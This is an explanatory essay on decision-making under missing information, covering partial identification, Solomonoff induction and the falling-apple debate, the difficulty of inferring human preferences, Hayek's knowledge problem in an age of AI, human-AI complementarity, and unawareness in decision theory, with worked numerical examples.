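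So A could be up to 62 points better than B or up to 38 points worse. Without further assumptions, such records can never show which of two treatments is better, however many patients they cover. The 20-point difference in recovery rates might exist only because doctors gave A to healthier patients.

The hospital can still limit its regret by splitting future patients between the two drugs. Giving everyone A risks losing 38 points and giving everyone B risks losing 62, but giving A to 62% of patients and B to the rest risks losing only 24. If the hospital also assigns the drugs at random, the two groups of patients will be similar, so comparing their outcomes will provide the evidence that its records lack.

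Real trials fall short of this ideal. Dominitz and Manski point out that patients drop out or do not take their assigned treatment, and that the people in a trial may differ from those a doctor later treats. They find a harder case in climate science, where several models fit the one climate history available but disagree about future warming.

### Why Dominitz and Manski doubt AI will do better

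Dominitz and Manski think intelligence lies in choosing which possibilities to take seriously, not in calculation. They regard a computer that calculates faster than a person as a tool, like an abacus. Considering too few possibilities amounts to incredible certitude, and considering too many ignores credible information.

They see no sign that machine learning is improving at this. In the published research they reviewed, developers mostly dealt with missing data by deleting incomplete cases or filling in invented values, assuming the data were missing at random. They found no work that used weak assumptions to calculate a range. They also object that the field has focused more on the quantity of data than its quality. They do not rule out that AI might one day find a better way to decide under uncertainty that people cannot yet imagine.

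Their evidence concerns the methods developers use to fill gaps in datasets. They did not test whether a language model can judge which assumptions are plausible in a particular case, the skill they call intelligence. Current models have been trained on a great deal of information about why people ignore surveys and why doctors choose one drug over another, which could help them set sensible limits.

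### Simplicity as a substitute for data

A more ambitious hope is that a powerful enough reasoner could do without much of the missing data by preferring simple explanations, a preference known as Occam's razor. Its most general mathematical form is Solomonoff induction, which considers every computer program that could have produced the observations and halves a program's weight for each additional bit of length. If the shortest program for a hypothesis is L bits long, the hypothesis has a starting probability roughly proportional to 2^(−L). The method assigns a probability to everything, including what nobody has observed, but it needs unlimited computing power.

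Dominitz and Manski criticise Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's earlier definition of machine intelligence for relying on this preference for simplicity. They object that people disagree about what counts as simple, and say they know of no serious reason to believe simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true. Simple parts combine into complex things throughout nature and society. Dominitz and Manski also ask why scientists should pick one hypothesis when they could report what every plausible hypothesis predicts.

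Learning theory offers a more modest defence of simplicity, which does not require the truth to be simple. A simple rule that fits many examples is less likely to have fitted them by luck, so it will probably fit further examples from the same source. But people who ignore a survey do not come from the same source as people who answer it. For the bus survey, the simplest assumption is that both groups think alike, and even perfect predictions of respondents' answers would not make that assumption safe.

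Occam's razor is better suited to physics, because short equations have turned out to describe a vast range of events. The best-known argument for how far reasoning could go with very little data comes from physics.

### A superintelligence and a falling apple

In 2008, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky published *That Alien Message*, a story in which stars begin to flicker in a pattern carrying one bit per second. They stop after about seven weeks, having sent a grid of 4,194,304 bits. Humanity, which has an average IQ of 140 in the story, spends ten years analysing it. Further grids arrive at ten-year intervals, and people gradually work out the physics of the senders' universe.

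Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein used his observations very inefficiently. He wrote that a superintelligence connected to a webcam would invent general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as a hypothesis by the third frame of a falling apple. The theory would perhaps not be the dominant hypothesis, compared with Newtonian mechanics, but "still a hypothesis under direct consideration". He added that the superintelligence might guess the theory from the first frame if it saw how a blade of grass bends.

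He accepted that there is a limit. One more bit cannot be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability, and a bit uncorrelated with a quantity reveals nothing about it. But he argued that the limit is far above what people achieve.

In 2023, a computational physicist who writes as titotal examined a stronger reading of the claim in detail. On this reading, the superintelligence would rank Newtonian gravity near the top of its list after three frames, and would consider general relativity fairly likely after one frame of an apple and one of grass.

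titotal grants that the first frames would reveal a lot. If the apple turns slightly between two frames, a reasoner could infer a solid object in three dimensions, and a third frame would suggest acceleration. After that, each frame mostly repeats what the earlier ones contained. The twenty-first frame adds very little to the first twenty.

The frames also lack the evidence needed to recognise gravity as an attraction between masses. Two apples of 100 grams, half a metre apart, pull on each other so weakly that in ten seconds each would move about a millionth of a millimetre. (titotal's figure is ten times smaller because of a slip that does not affect the argument.) A gentle breeze pushes on an apple billions of times harder. The webcam shows two apples falling side by side without approaching each other, which looks like evidence against attraction. When Henry Cavendish measured the attraction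 between objects in a laboratory, he needed balls of about 160 kg, a very sensitive balance and an enclosure to keep out moving air.

Many other theories fit the frames equally well. The camera might be in an accelerating spaceship, or the ground might pull on everything with a constant force. To explain the fall by attraction between masses, the reasoner has to assume an unseen object about 10²⁵ times as heavy as the apple, which Occam's razor counts against. Even a reasoner who guessed this could not check that the force weakens with the square of the distance, because the apple's distance from the Earth's centre hardly changes.

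General relativity is further out of reach, because its predictions differ from Newton's by tiny amounts in ordinary conditions. Astronomers found one difference in Mercury's orbit, which shifts by about a hundredth of a degree per century more than Newton's theory predicts. They found another during a solar eclipse, when they measured starlight bending by less than a thousandth of a degree as it passed the Sun. The blade of grass would not help, since its shape depends on its weight and stiffness, which the reasoner does not know.

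titotal ends with a trick. The post included pictures of an apple and some grass for readers to study, and both came from computer graphics software that contained neither Newton's law of gravity nor Einstein's. A reasoner that deduced general relativity from them would have been wrong about the world that produced them.

### Counting bits

Defenders of Yudkowsky's claim reply that titotal treats the superintelligence too much like a human physicist. Some estimate that the laws of physics would fit in less than a kilobyte of code. A few images contain megabytes, which they argue is more than enough to single out the right laws. They add that general relativity may be about as simple as Newton's theory to anyone fluent in the right mathematics. A real photograph would also contain traces of other physics, such as colour fringes from the lens, which might lead to a theory of light and from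 there to relativity.

Counting bits in this way leaves out whether the bits distinguish between the theories. For two theories A and B and data D, Bayes' rule gives

P(A|D) / P(B|D) = [P(D|A) / P(D|B)] × [P(A) / P(B)]

If both theories predict the same pixels, the first ratio on the right is 1, and the odds don't change. Suppose the shortest program for general relativity is 50 bits longer than the one for Newton's theory. Solomonoff induction then starts with odds of about 10¹⁵ to 1 against general relativity, and those odds stay the same whether the video of falling apples has three frames or three million. If the program were 50 bits shorter instead, the odds would favour general relativity by the same margin, again regardless of the video.

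A theory's length also depends on the programming language it is written in. Changing the language can change the difference in length between two theories by a constant, and data that both theories predict equally well can never cancel that change. A complete hypothesis must also describe the camera, the apple and where they are, which may take far more bits than the laws. Colour fringes carry some information about light, but titotal notes that three colour channels are too few to recover a spectrum.

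Yudkowsky's claim, as he worded it, may well be true. It requires only that a superintelligence consider general relativity, and Solomonoff induction gives every computable theory some probability from the start. But considering a theory is of little practical use until something favours it over its rivals. In Yudkowsky's story, ten years of work on the first grid leave two leading theories, one involving a five-dimensional space and the other a cellular automaton. The first 128 bits of the second grid are enough to decide between them.

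### Inferring what people want

Simplicity is harder to rely on when inferring human preferences. Developers would like AI systems to learn what people want by watching what they do, a method called inverse reinforcement learning, but people make mistakes. Someone who eats cake every evening may love cake, or may want to lose weight and lack self-control. An observer who knew nothing about people beyond this behaviour could even suppose that the person hates cake and always does the opposite of what they want.

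In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), Mindermann and Armstrong proved a formal version of this difficulty. They describe a person by a reward function R, which scores how much the person wants each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns those preferences into behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's rationality and biases. If π is the person's complete behaviour, then p(R) = π.

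They assume that the AI already knows the person's behaviour, π, perfectly, so watching for longer would teach it nothing. For any reward function, some planner would still produce π, because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce the same behaviour. So behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward function the person might have. Everitt and colleagues prove a related result that, whatever the AI does on the person's behalf, its regret under some reward function is at least half the worst possible regret.

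Surprisingly, Occam's razor does not solve the problem. Mindermann and Armstrong measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest program that produces it, and describe three absurd explanations whose programs are nearly as short as possible.

| The person | Planner | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| wants nothing | always produces the observed behaviour | 0 for everything |
| is perfectly rational | picks the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever they do, 0 for anything else |
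| is perfectly perverse | picks the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever they do, 0 for anything else |

Any explanation that fits must contain enough information to produce π, so it cannot be much shorter than the shortest program for π. Each absurd explanation needs only that program and a few extra lines. It is therefore at most a small constant longer than the shortest possible explanation, in any programming language that can express those lines briefly.

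A sensible explanation also has a reversed version that is almost as simple. If planner p and reward R fit the behaviour, so do −p and −R, where −p is a planner that pursues the opposite of the reward it receives. The two minus signs add a few bits at most, so simplicity barely distinguishes a person's real preferences from their exact opposites.

Mindermann and Armstrong proved these results, but they argued, without proving it, that the sensible explanation is much longer than the absurd ones. Their main reason is that the sensible explanation must include many details about human biases, such as why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, and nobody has found a simple procedure for identifying them.

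Critics reply that the sensible explanation might be the shortest way to produce the behaviour, since real wants and biases presumably cause it. They add that similar reasoning would count against physics, where an absurd law that lists every event could also explain the whole history of the universe. The first objection is fair, but it does not solve the problem of opposites. The comparison with physics is weaker than it looks. The shortest explanation is enough to predict events or a person's behaviour, but to help that person, an AI also has to know which part of the explanation is the goal and which part is the mistake.

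People constantly guess what others want, and their guesses often agree. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that people must share assumptions about preferences and rationality that they did not learn from observing behaviour. An AI could use the same assumptions if developers found a way to supply them.

Another option is to collect a different kind of data. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes training a system on behaviour in tasks where the reward is known, so that it learns how people act when they want a particular thing. This replaces the missing information with an assumption that people make similar mistakes in tasks where the reward is unknown. That assumption is easier to defend than a general preference for simplicity.

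As with the bus route, a good decision may not require the full answer. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a proof that rewards inferred in sufficiently varied environments can carry over to new ones even if they are not fully determined. But variety does not remove Mindermann and Armstrong's problem, because the planner stays unknown in every environment. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) applies the method of ranges to AI systems by working out the set of actions an AI might take in a new situation, given everything its past behaviour leaves open about its model of the world.

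### Where better assumptions could come from

An assumption can replace missing data only if it is true. Suppose the net benefit of opening the bus route is the share of users minus 0.65. Without an assumption about non-respondents, a city following the minimax-regret rule would not open it. An analyst who assumes that answers are missing at random expects a share of 70%, so she opens the route and expects a gain of 0.05. If the assumption is right, the city gains that amount. If only 30% of the non-respondents would use the bus, the true share is 54%, and the same reasoning leads to a loss of 0.11.

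Better reasoning can still help, because an identification problem is a limit of one kind of data, and a reasoner usually has other information. The city may have ticket sales from a similar route, or know that most non-respondents own cars. An analyst who overlooks such facts has a computation gap, which a more capable system could close by recognizing that they are relevant. This is the weak point in Dominitz and Manski's pessimism, because they show that the survey alone cannot determine the share, but not that people already make the best use of everything else they know.

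There is some evidence that AI can find useful assumptions. Economists often look for an instrumental variable, which affects who gets a treatment but affects the outcome only through that treatment. Suppose living near a college makes people 20 percentage points more likely to attend and raises average earnings by $1,000 a year. If distance affects earnings only through attendance, then attending raises earnings by an average of $1,000 / 0.2 = $5,000 a year for the people whose choice depended on distance. If towns with colleges also have better jobs, the estimate is wrong, and the error may not show up in the data.

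Han (2024), in *Mining Causality*, used GPT-4 to search for new instruments. One prompt had the model play a student deciding whether to go to college and list 40 factors that could affect the decision and would affect later earnings only through it. A second prompt had it keep only the factors unrelated to variables such as ability and school quality. Economists who rated the results considered some of them new and at least as likely to be valid as the best-known instruments.

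Their ratings are opinions about plausibility, since the key assumption normally can't be tested. Having several instruments allows a partial check. If they should all measure the same effect but give different answers, at least one must be invalid. A system that proposes many candidates therefore makes it easier to check instruments as well as find them. Agreement would not prove the instruments valid, since they could share a flaw.

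Models are less reliable at getting every detail of such an analysis right. *CausalReasoningBenchmark* (Sawarni, Tan and Syrgkanis, 2026) tested GPT-5.3 on 174 causal questions with real datasets, mostly from published political science. The model chose the right general method for 81% of the questions but got every part of the specification right for only 38%. In 42 cases it left out variables that the analysis needed to account for. In 24 cases, all based on data about home visits to infants, it treated the study as a randomised trial although the description did not say that visits were assigned at random. Many of these 24 cases were also among the 42.

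The 38% probably understates the model's ability. The benchmark accepts only one answer per question, and 28 of the failures involved confusing two technical names for an effect. The model's numerical estimate fell within the reference answer's margin of error 83% of the time. Even so, an analyst who wrongly assumes that treatment was random skips the question of whether the data can identify the effect, and correct arithmetic afterwards will not reveal the error.

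When no available fact supports an assumption, a better reasoner may still be able to design an experiment that makes the assumption unnecessary, as Cavendish did for gravity. In *ACED*, Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested models on simulated production systems with hidden faults, where most fixes chosen without testing failed because of misleading correlations. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, both explained and repaired the fault in 43% of cases, with up to 15 experiments allowed in each. Models that tried a working fix almost always recommended it, so the models' main difficulty was deciding what to test.

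## Knowledge that people hold and systems do not

The residents who ignored the bus survey knew whether they would use the new route, but no analyst could work out their answers from the survey. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, the economist Friedrich Hayek (1945) argued that much of the knowledge an economy depends on is likewise held by individuals, so no central planner can make full use of it. Economists disagree about whether AI changes this.

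### Hayek's case against the central planner

Hayek accepted that a planner with all the relevant information would face a problem "purely one of logic". Such a planner could have a computation gap but no information gap. He argued that no planner can ever have all this information, because of the nature of useful knowledge.

Systems lack some of what people know partly because that knowledge is scattered. Each person has only part of it, and the parts are incomplete and often contradict each other. Much of it is also local. Hayek was thinking more of facts such as which machine is idle, who has surplus stock, or which cargo ship is about to sail half empty than of scientific laws.

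These facts soon go out of date. Hayek thought economic problems arise only because circumstances change and people have to keep adjusting to things they did not know the day before. A central authority would have to work from statistics, which lump together goods that differ in location or quality.

Suppose a firm has two warehouses, and each is equally likely to have ten pallets too many or ten too few. If one has too many and the other too few, moving ten pallets between them gains 100, while sending a lorry the wrong way loses 100. Head office sees only the firm's total stock. Half the time the total is balanced, and head office can infer that a lorry should go but not in which direction, so its expected gain from guessing is zero. If the two warehouse managers phone each other, they gain 100 in these cases, or 50 on average across all cases. The total is a garbling, in Blackwell's sense,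 of what the managers know, and no analysis of it can recover the 50.

Hayek concluded that the "man on the spot" should make such decisions. That person also needs to know what is happening elsewhere, and market prices provide a very short summary. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises and people all over the world use less of it, although hardly any of them know why.

Another claim central to Hayek's argument, according to Zou (2025) in *AI, Central Planning, and Hayek's Knowledge Problem*, is that some knowledge arises only when people act. A shopkeeper, for example, finds out what customers will pay for a new product by putting it on sale. Until then, that knowledge may not exist, because the customers haven't thought about it.

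### Four reasons a system may lack knowledge

Whether more computation can help depends on why the knowledge is missing. If nobody recorded a fact, computation can help only if the fact left traces in other records. For example, if a popular item suddenly stops selling in one shop, a good analyst at head office may infer that the shelf is empty. If the fact left no traces, somebody has to observe it.

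In other cases, people can't put what they know into words. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called this tacit knowledge and summed it up in 1966 as "we can know more than we can tell". Most cyclists, for example, can't explain how they keep their balance.

Tacit knowledge may still show in what people do. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) tested this with maths tutoring. Earlier researchers had interviewed four expert tutors about how they respond to a pupil's mistake and turned their answers into a three-step guide. Cho and colleagues gave GPT-4o 320 real exchanges that ended in a pupil's mistake, each with one reply from a novice tutor and one from an expert, and had it write a guide to the experts' thinking. They also had it write a guide without seeing any exchanges.

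Then 456 people with no experience of tutoring maths replied to pupils' mistakes, using either one of the guides or no guide. The table shows how far below the experts' replies their replies scored on a 10-point scale.

| Guide | Shortfall |
|---|---|
| none | 0.84 |
| the experts' own account | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o, without the exchanges | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o, with the exchanges but limited to three steps | 0.46 |
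| GPT-4o, with the exchanges and no limit | −0.09 |

The best guide came from a model that had seen the experts' exchanges and could describe their approach freely. Without the exchanges, GPT-4o's guide was no better than the experts' own, so the improvement required new evidence as well as inference. But the advantage disappeared when the guide was limited to three steps, which suggests that the experts' guide may have suffered partly from its format. The best guide also improved how caring the replies were more clearly than how useful they were, and GPT-4o did the main scoring.

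Some expertise leaves no such record. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) reports Collins and Thorne's argument that scientists learn which papers to take seriously by talking within small, closed groups, and that language models can't currently access this knowledge. Recordings of those conversations might change that, but better reasoning about the published papers might not.

People also withhold what they know. *Hivemind* (2026) proposes a system in which employees' AI agents share knowledge on their behalf, but acknowledges that the system can't make people share what they prefer to keep to themselves. A factory manager who admits that a machine is idle may lose it to another factory. Better inference could expose a false report by comparing it with the factory's electricity bill, but managers who know how head office checks their reports can adapt. A capable system might help more by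 designing rewards that make honesty worthwhile.

Finally, the knowledge may not exist yet. Computation can produce it only if what is already known implies the answer, as the axioms of mathematics did for the Riemann hypothesis. If people in a neighbourhood will form their opinion of a new dish by tasting it, existing records may not settle whether they will like it. Better reasoning can suggest which dishes are worth trying, but someone still has to cook them and let people taste them to find out.

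### How AI could weaken Hayek's argument

*AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) argues that AI favours central control because it turns local knowledge into transferable data and lets one decision maker process much more of that data. The paper builds both effects into a model of who should own a firm's assets.

In the simplest version, a head office works with two café managers. Each of the three puts in effort that no contract can specify, such as learning what people in the neighbourhood like to eat. They then divide the proceeds by the Shapley value, under which each receives the average amount they would add to the group's output by joining it, taken over all the orders in which the three could join. Owning assets gives people more reason to put in effort, because they can produce more before the others join.

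Let v be the output that a little extra effort by a manager adds when she works with head office and only her own café's assets. Coordinating both cafés multiplies v by λ, and working without head office multiplies it by α ≤ 1. The table gives the manager's reward for the extra effort, omitting a part that is the same in every case.

| Who owns the cafés | Reward | If λ = 2 and α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
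| head office, which also has the local knowledge | λv/6 | 0.33v |
| head office, but only managers have the local knowledge | v/6 | 0.17v |
| the managers | v/6 + αv/2 | 0.27v |

The manager arrives immediately after head office and before the other manager in one-sixth of the possible orders. She arrives before head office in half of them, and in those orders only her own assets are useful to her.

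If managers can't pass on their local knowledge, head office can't use the second café until its manager arrives. Owning both cafés then brings no gain from coordination, and the firm does better if the managers own them, as Hayek concluded. If AI can record the knowledge and pass it on, the gain from coordination returns. Central ownership is then certain to be better when λ > 1 + 3α (1.6 in the example), and it may be better below that.

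The other part of the model limits how much head office can process. With N similar cafés, of which head office can process K, central ownership is certain to be better when

λ > (N/K) × [1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)]

With 100 cafés and the same α, λ must exceed 4.8 if head office can process 25 of them, but only 1.2 if it can process them all. If λ is 2, the condition holds once head office can process 61 cafés.

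Passing on local knowledge narrows an information gap, while raising K narrows a computation gap. In this model, more processing power doesn't help head office if managers can't pass on what they know. The model doesn't account for managers misreporting what they know.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give early examples from retailing. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used a central computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough and hand out free samples. Walmart began linking its stores to headquarters by satellite in 1987, and central managers came to decide what each store stocked. Between 1977 and 2007, single-shop businesses' share of US retail sales and jobs fell from about half to about a third. These changes show that recording and transmitting local facts can move decisions to the centre, but they predate modern AI, and chain stores had other advantages too.

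Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also discuss what may keep decisions local. People often read faces and voices better than machines do, and rare situations leave little data to learn from. Distance can keep decisions local even if AI makes all of them. A signal takes about 3 to 22 minutes each way between Earth and Mars, so a rover there has to act on its own. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect such exceptions to account for a shrinking share of the economy as AI improves.

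### Replies to the case for central control

*Economic Institutions of Artificial Intelligence* replies that AI can process information but can't have the knowledge Hayek was writing about, because that knowledge arises only when people act and make judgements in a market. On this view, planning inside a company works because the company can consult prices set outside it, and AI doesn't remove that dependence. The article treats AI as a mechanism that works out answers in advance, away from the market. This describes a planning ministry's computer better than an AI agent that sets prices, sees what sells and adjusts. Such an agent could learn much of what a shopkeeper learns, but only by taking part in the market.

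The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024) similarly argues in *The AI Calculation Debate* that no person or AI could have predicted in 2005 that Taylor Swift would become a worldwide star. He attributes this to inadequate data rather than randomness, because such success depends on an enormous number of factors and on how people influence each other. According to The Regulatory Review's *Taking AI Ignorance Seriously*, he accepts that a system that knew everything might make such a prediction, and that a powerful AI with enough data might give an accurate range of probabilities.

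Given that second concession, Sunstein's examples make an information gap plausible but don't show how much it would reduce the value of decisions such as which singers to sign. A record company doesn't need to know who will become a star. If it could pick singers with a 1 in 100 chance of success instead of 1 in 1,000, it would do far better, even though nearly all of its choices would still fail.

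The AI company Thinking Machines has based its strategy on the ideas of Hayek and Polanyi. Its July 2026 statement, *The Future Worth Building Is Human*, accepts that intelligence alone is enough in chess and mathematics, where the goal is fixed and easy to state and no relevant knowledge is hidden. It argues that the work of chefs and shopkeepers is different, because outsiders can't easily see their aims or know-how, and both keep changing with experience. The company therefore wants organisations to train their own models and update them as their knowledge changes.

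Thinking Machines builds tools for this kind of training, so it benefits if customers accept the argument. Its proposal also supports part of Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's case, because a model that has learned a shop's know-how stores it in a form that others could copy. Whether the know-how stays in the shop would then depend on who controls the model.

### Measuring what a person adds

These arguments concern whole economies, but the same question arises whenever a person works alongside an AI system. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* gives a way to measure how much the person's judgement adds:

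value added = R(AI's prediction and person's judgement) − R(AI's prediction)

R is the best expected result anyone could get from the evidence in brackets, so the measure is how much that result can improve when the person's judgement is added to the AI's prediction. To estimate it, Guo and colleagues train two statistical models on past cases with known outcomes. One predicts the outcome from the AI's prediction alone, and the other also uses the person's judgement. They then compare the results of acting on each model's predictions. The method assumes that any information a person uses will show up in their judgements.

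They applied it to chest X-rays, using blood tests to determine which patients had heart problems. Radiologists' reports added information to the predictions of all five AI models tested. Each model also added information to the reports, amounting to at least 20% of the total value available from the reports and the models together.

The radiologists may have known something about the patient that the image didn't contain, which would be private information, or they may have noticed something in the image that the models missed, which would be a computation gap in the models. *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* describes how one could distinguish the two, by checking whether a person's judgement improves on ideal use of the recorded evidence. If it does, the person knows something the record lacks. But nobody can calculate the ideal use of an X-ray, so Guo and colleagues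 could compare the radiologists only with the models' predictions.

An experiment can avoid this difficulty by controlling what each side knows. Guo and colleagues had 421 people guess the prices of houses in Ames, Iowa, before and after seeing an AI's prediction. People saw six facts about each house, but two had rescaled values and meaningless labels such as "Feature X", so only an AI could make much use of them. One AI used only the four clear facts. Another used all six, with noise added so that both AIs were wrong by about 14% on average.

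By the researchers' measure, the AI with six facts could reduce the error by 4.6 percentage points beyond the best possible use of people's own guesses, and the AI with four facts by 2.0. But people's actual errors fell by similar amounts, 6.2 points with the first AI and 6.0 with the second. These falls are larger than the estimates because people had not made the best use of their own guesses. With an explanation that highlighted where the AI had information people lacked, errors fell by 6.9 and 5.3 points. Two equally accurate advisers can therefore differ in how useful they are to the same person, but that person may need help to benefit from the difference.

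### When adding a person makes the result worse

Someone can have valuable private information and still make the result worse by using it badly. Suppose an AI reads patients' files perfectly and scores 21.2, and a doctor then examines the same patients. The examination is as accurate as the file, and its errors are independent of the file's. The best rule is to treat everyone whom either the file or the examination identifies as ill, which scores 23.5, 2.3 points more than the AI alone. A cautious doctor who treats only patients whom both identify as ill scores 18.9, 2.3 points less than the AI.

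Guo and colleagues found a large loss of this kind in data from an earlier experiment, in which 5,524 people judged whether videos were fake, once on their own and once after seeing an AI's prediction. The table shows how much of the available information each set of judgements contained, measured by its value for the decision. The available information consists of the judgements themselves and seven features of the videos, such as a flickering face.

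| Source | Share of the available value |
|---|---|
| people alone | about 15% |
| people who had seen the AI's prediction | about 30% |
| the AI's prediction alone | about 65% |

Seeing the AI's prediction helped people, but their revised answers were still worth less than the prediction alone. Guo and colleagues also cite a 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues, which combined many experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone.

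People can also give too much weight to information they have. *The Use of Algorithms in Society* reports that judges deciding on bail, unlike algorithms, show biases related to the current charge and the defendant's mugshot. Seeing more of the defendant than an algorithm does may therefore make a judge's decision less accurate.

Another common mistake is to count the same evidence twice. Suppose a patient has a 5% chance of illness, and a laboratory result is four times as likely in ill patients as in healthy ones. The result raises the chance to about 17%, which is below the break-even point of 28.6%, so the doctor shouldn't treat. The doctor then consults an AI that has seen only the same result and reports that it points to illness. If the doctor takes this as independent confirmation, the chance appears to rise to 46%, and treatment seems worthwhile. Treating such patients actually loses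 an average of 15.7 points each.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* analyses this mistake, which economists call correlation neglect. In its model, AI advice helps when the benefit of its new information exceeds the loss from misusing the advice. If the AI and the person rely on mostly different evidence, even a weak AI helps. If they share a moderate amount of evidence, a weak AI makes the person's decisions worse and only a stronger one improves them. If they share most of it, the person should decide alone if the AI is weak, and the AI should decide alone if it is strong.

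In this model, the share of the AI's information that the person already has stays roughly constant as the AI improves, provided the AI keeps drawing on the same pool of sources. A more capable AI therefore doesn't necessarily acquire what only the person knows. But if people don't get better at using its advice, the AI eventually does best alone, because the person's mistakes outweigh the benefit of their private information. The *Bayesian Framework* cites a study by Agarwal and colleagues as evidence that such mistakes happen in practice. In some circumstances, AI predictions made radiologists' diagnoses worse because the radiologists combined them poorly with their own information.

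An alternative is to have the person report a judgement and let an algorithm combine it with the AI's prediction, so that the person doesn't have to decide how much weight to give the AI. Alur and colleagues proposed such a method in 2024 for cases that a person can tell apart but an algorithm can't. It requires past cases that include both the person's judgements and the AI's predictions. Peng and colleagues showed in 2025 that, without such data, no way of combining two well-calibrated predictions is guaranteed to do better than both, except under restrictive conditions.

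## Considerations nobody has listed

Combining a person's judgement with an AI's prediction helps only with possibilities that at least one of them accounts for. Sometimes nobody has thought of the possibility that matters most. Decision theorists call this unawareness, and it affects both the decision and the value of information.

### Why the calculation needs a list

To work out what a test is worth, a doctor considers every possible result and compares the available treatments for every illness the patient might have. The doctor must therefore list all of these first. The essay *Value of information* calls this a "small world" assumption, because the analysis assumes that its model is complete. It adds that when choosing a career, identifying the options is probably harder than picking one.

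Suppose a doctor sees patients with a cough and has thought only of bacterial and viral infections, but 5% of the patients have a fungal infection, and treating it would be worth 300. A perfect test for the fungus would be worth 0.05 × 300 = 15 per patient. The doctor calculates that it is worth nothing, because it can't change the treatment for either infection the doctor has considered, and so doesn't order it.

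Being unaware of a possible diagnosis is different from thinking it unlikely. Suppose a certain shadow on an X-ray is 50 times as likely with a fungal infection as with a bacterial or viral one. A doctor who had given a fungal infection a 1% chance would raise that to about 34% after seeing the shadow. A doctor who had never thought of a fungal infection could only use Bayes' rule to divide all the probability between bacteria and viruses, and so might become almost certain of a wrong diagnosis.

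The doctor could add an entry for "something else" and give it a 1% chance. But the doctor would also need to know how often "something else" causes such a shadow and how well each treatment works against it. A hospital that records its missed diagnoses may have rough answers, but no such records exist for a new kind of decision.

In *Beyond Uncertainty*, the philosophers Steele and Stefánsson count someone as aware of a possibility if they could take it into account in a decision without further evidence or reflection. People can therefore be unaware of something because they lack the concept or because it has slipped their mind. In one of their examples, a conservationist considers releasing a moth to eat an invasive cactus, but doesn't consider that the moth might eat native plants instead. In another, Iceland's leaders built a hydropower plant in 1904 without taking climate change into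 account. Scientists had discovered in the 19th century that human activity could warm the climate, but few people knew this until the 1970s.

### Revising beliefs when the list grows

*Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2010; published in a journal in 2013) proposes rules for revising beliefs when someone discovers a new possibility. It defines a state as a complete statement of what each available action would lead to, so n actions and m possible consequences give mⁿ conceivable states.

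With two drugs, each of which either cures the patient or doesn't, there are 2² = 4 states. If doctors discover a new consequence, such as a cure that leaves the patient deaf, the number rises to 3² = 9. If they instead discover a third drug, the original four states become 2³ = 8, because each splits into one in which the new drug works and one in which it doesn't.

People can also discover a link between a familiar action and a familiar consequence. French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, and mosquitoes that carried yellow fever bred in the bowls. The doctors knew about the bowls and the disease but did not think that one could contribute to the other. Ordinary Bayesian updating can't correct such a mistake, because no evidence can raise a probability of zero.

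Karni and Vierø's rule keeps the relative probabilities of the old states the same:

P_new(s) / P_new(t) = P_old(s) / P_old(t)

for any two old states s and t. Suppose the doctor thought that a cough was 60% likely to be bacterial and 40% likely to be viral. After learning about the fungus, the doctor gives it 20%. The other probabilities fall to 48% and 32%, which keeps their ratio at 3 to 2. If a test later rules out the fungus, Bayes' rule restores the original 60% and 40%.

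The rule doesn't determine the 20%. Karni and Vierø reply that ordinary Bayesian theory doesn't determine its starting probabilities either. That is true, but it means the rule can keep a doctor consistent without showing how common the fungus is.

Keeping the ratios the same can also be a mistake. If fungal infections look much like bacterial ones, the doctor has probably been mistaking them for bacterial, and most of the 20 points should come from the 60% assigned to bacterial infection. Steele and Stefánsson also give counterexamples to the rule, and accept that new awareness can change beliefs in radical and unpredictable ways.

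Karni and Vierø's later paper, *Awareness of unawareness* (2017), models a decision maker who can expect discoveries that they can't yet imagine. The model assigns a probability to discovering an unknown consequence and a utility to that consequence. In the original patient example, treating everyone had an expected payoff of 2. Suppose treatment also has a 1% chance of some unimagined consequence with payoff u. The expected payoff is then 0.99 × 2 + 0.01u, and treatment stops being worthwhile if u is below −198.

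The doctor can't look up u, because nobody can describe the consequence and it may not exist. In Karni and Vierø's theory, u reflects the decision maker's own choices, so it measures how wary they are of the unknown but provides no evidence about whether that wariness is justified.

### What becoming aware is worth

*The value of information and the value of awareness* (Quiggin, 2013; journal version 2016) compares the benefit of thinking of a possibility with the benefit of then learning whether it is true. For example, suppose a farmer faces a year that is equally likely to be wet or dry. The most the farmer can earn in one kind of year by preparing only for that kind is y\*, and the most the farmer can guarantee whether the year is wet or dry is ȳ.

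A farmer who has never thought of dry years prepares only for wet ones, and earns y\*/2 on average. One who has thought of both but doesn't know which is coming earns ȳ. One who knows which is coming earns y\*. So

value of awareness = ȳ − y\*/2

value of information = y\* − ȳ

and the two always add up to y\*/2. The table shows three farms on which y\* is 100.

| The farmer's options | ȳ | Value of awareness | Value of information |
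|---|---|---|---|
| each field can be prepared for only one kind of year | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| preparing for both kinds involves a moderate sacrifice | 71 | 21 | 29 |
| one crop does well in both kinds, at almost no extra cost | about 100 | about 50 | about 0 |

The total gain is always 50 because the unaware farmer averages 50 and the fully informed farmer earns 100. The farmer's options affect only ȳ, which determines how much of that gain comes from awareness and how much from information.

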